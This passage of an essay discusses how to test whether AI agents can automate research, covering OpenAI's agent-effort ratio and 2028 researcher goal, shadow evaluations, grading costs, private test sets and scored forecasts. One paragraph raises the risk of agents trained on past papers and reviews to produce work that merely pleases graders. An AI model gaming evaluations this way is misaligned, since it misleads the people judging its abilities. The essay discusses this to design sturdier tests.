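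Fortune (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor by mid-August. This ratio shows that researchers rely heavily on agents, but not how often the agents succeed or how much faster research has become. A lab could raise it by running more agents on tasks they fail at.

OpenAI probably met its definition of an intern. Other companies' agents can do well-defined research tasks that take people days, so it would be surprising if OpenAI's could not. But this does little to settle the dispute, because Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that agents are good at well-defined tasks. Their doubts are about work that OpenAI's definition doesn't cover.

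OpenAI still aims to have a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. Such a researcher would presumably have to do what skeptics say agents can't, so this goal could become a very good test. OpenAI has more than a year to say what the researcher must be able to do, how likely it thinks success is, and which outsiders will decide. It could, for example, promise acceptable papers in at least 10 of 20 shadow evaluations on questions that someone else chooses. If it waits until March 2028 to define success, skeptics will suspect that it chose a definition its system already met. Skeptics who want to make that complaint should publish their own definition first.

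### What the tests cost

Good tests are expensive. At the original budget of $3,000 each, 20 shadow evaluations would cost $60,000 in model calls, plus computing power for the experiments. Graders are harder to find than funding, because if each one spends three days on a paper, the project needs 60 days of work from people who have a suitable unpublished paper of their own. TasteVal's human baseline cost about $219,000 if each of its 24 experts made one attempt, at an average of $9,123.

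Withholding TasteVal's tasks keeps labs from training on them, but it also prevents skeptics from checking whether the tasks are fair. Whoever loses can then claim that they weren't. The parties could let a judge they both trust inspect the tasks in advance, then publish everything after the deadline. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organizations outside the leading AI companies keep test sets private and continually write new ones, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

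Labs can also learn from a published forecast what to aim for. An AI company could train its agents on thousands of old papers and their reviews until they learned to write what reviewers like. If the agents' papers were correct and useful, the agents would have the ability, and the skeptic should concede. If the papers only looked good, authors who had spent months on the same question would be harder to fool than ordinary reviewers. The forecast of research speed also protects against this, because papers that merely please graders won't help a lab build better models.

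The claim that AI will not automate research soon is too broad for any single test, because it covers problem choice, interpretation, computing power and obstacles that nobody has named yet. A skeptic could offer one spectacular test, such as an AI founding a new field of science, but an AI would pass it too late for the result to be a useful warning. She would do better to publish ten narrower forecasts and be judged by her average Brier score. She could get three or four wrong and still have good reason to remain skeptical, provided that the optimists had not also predicted the ones she got right.
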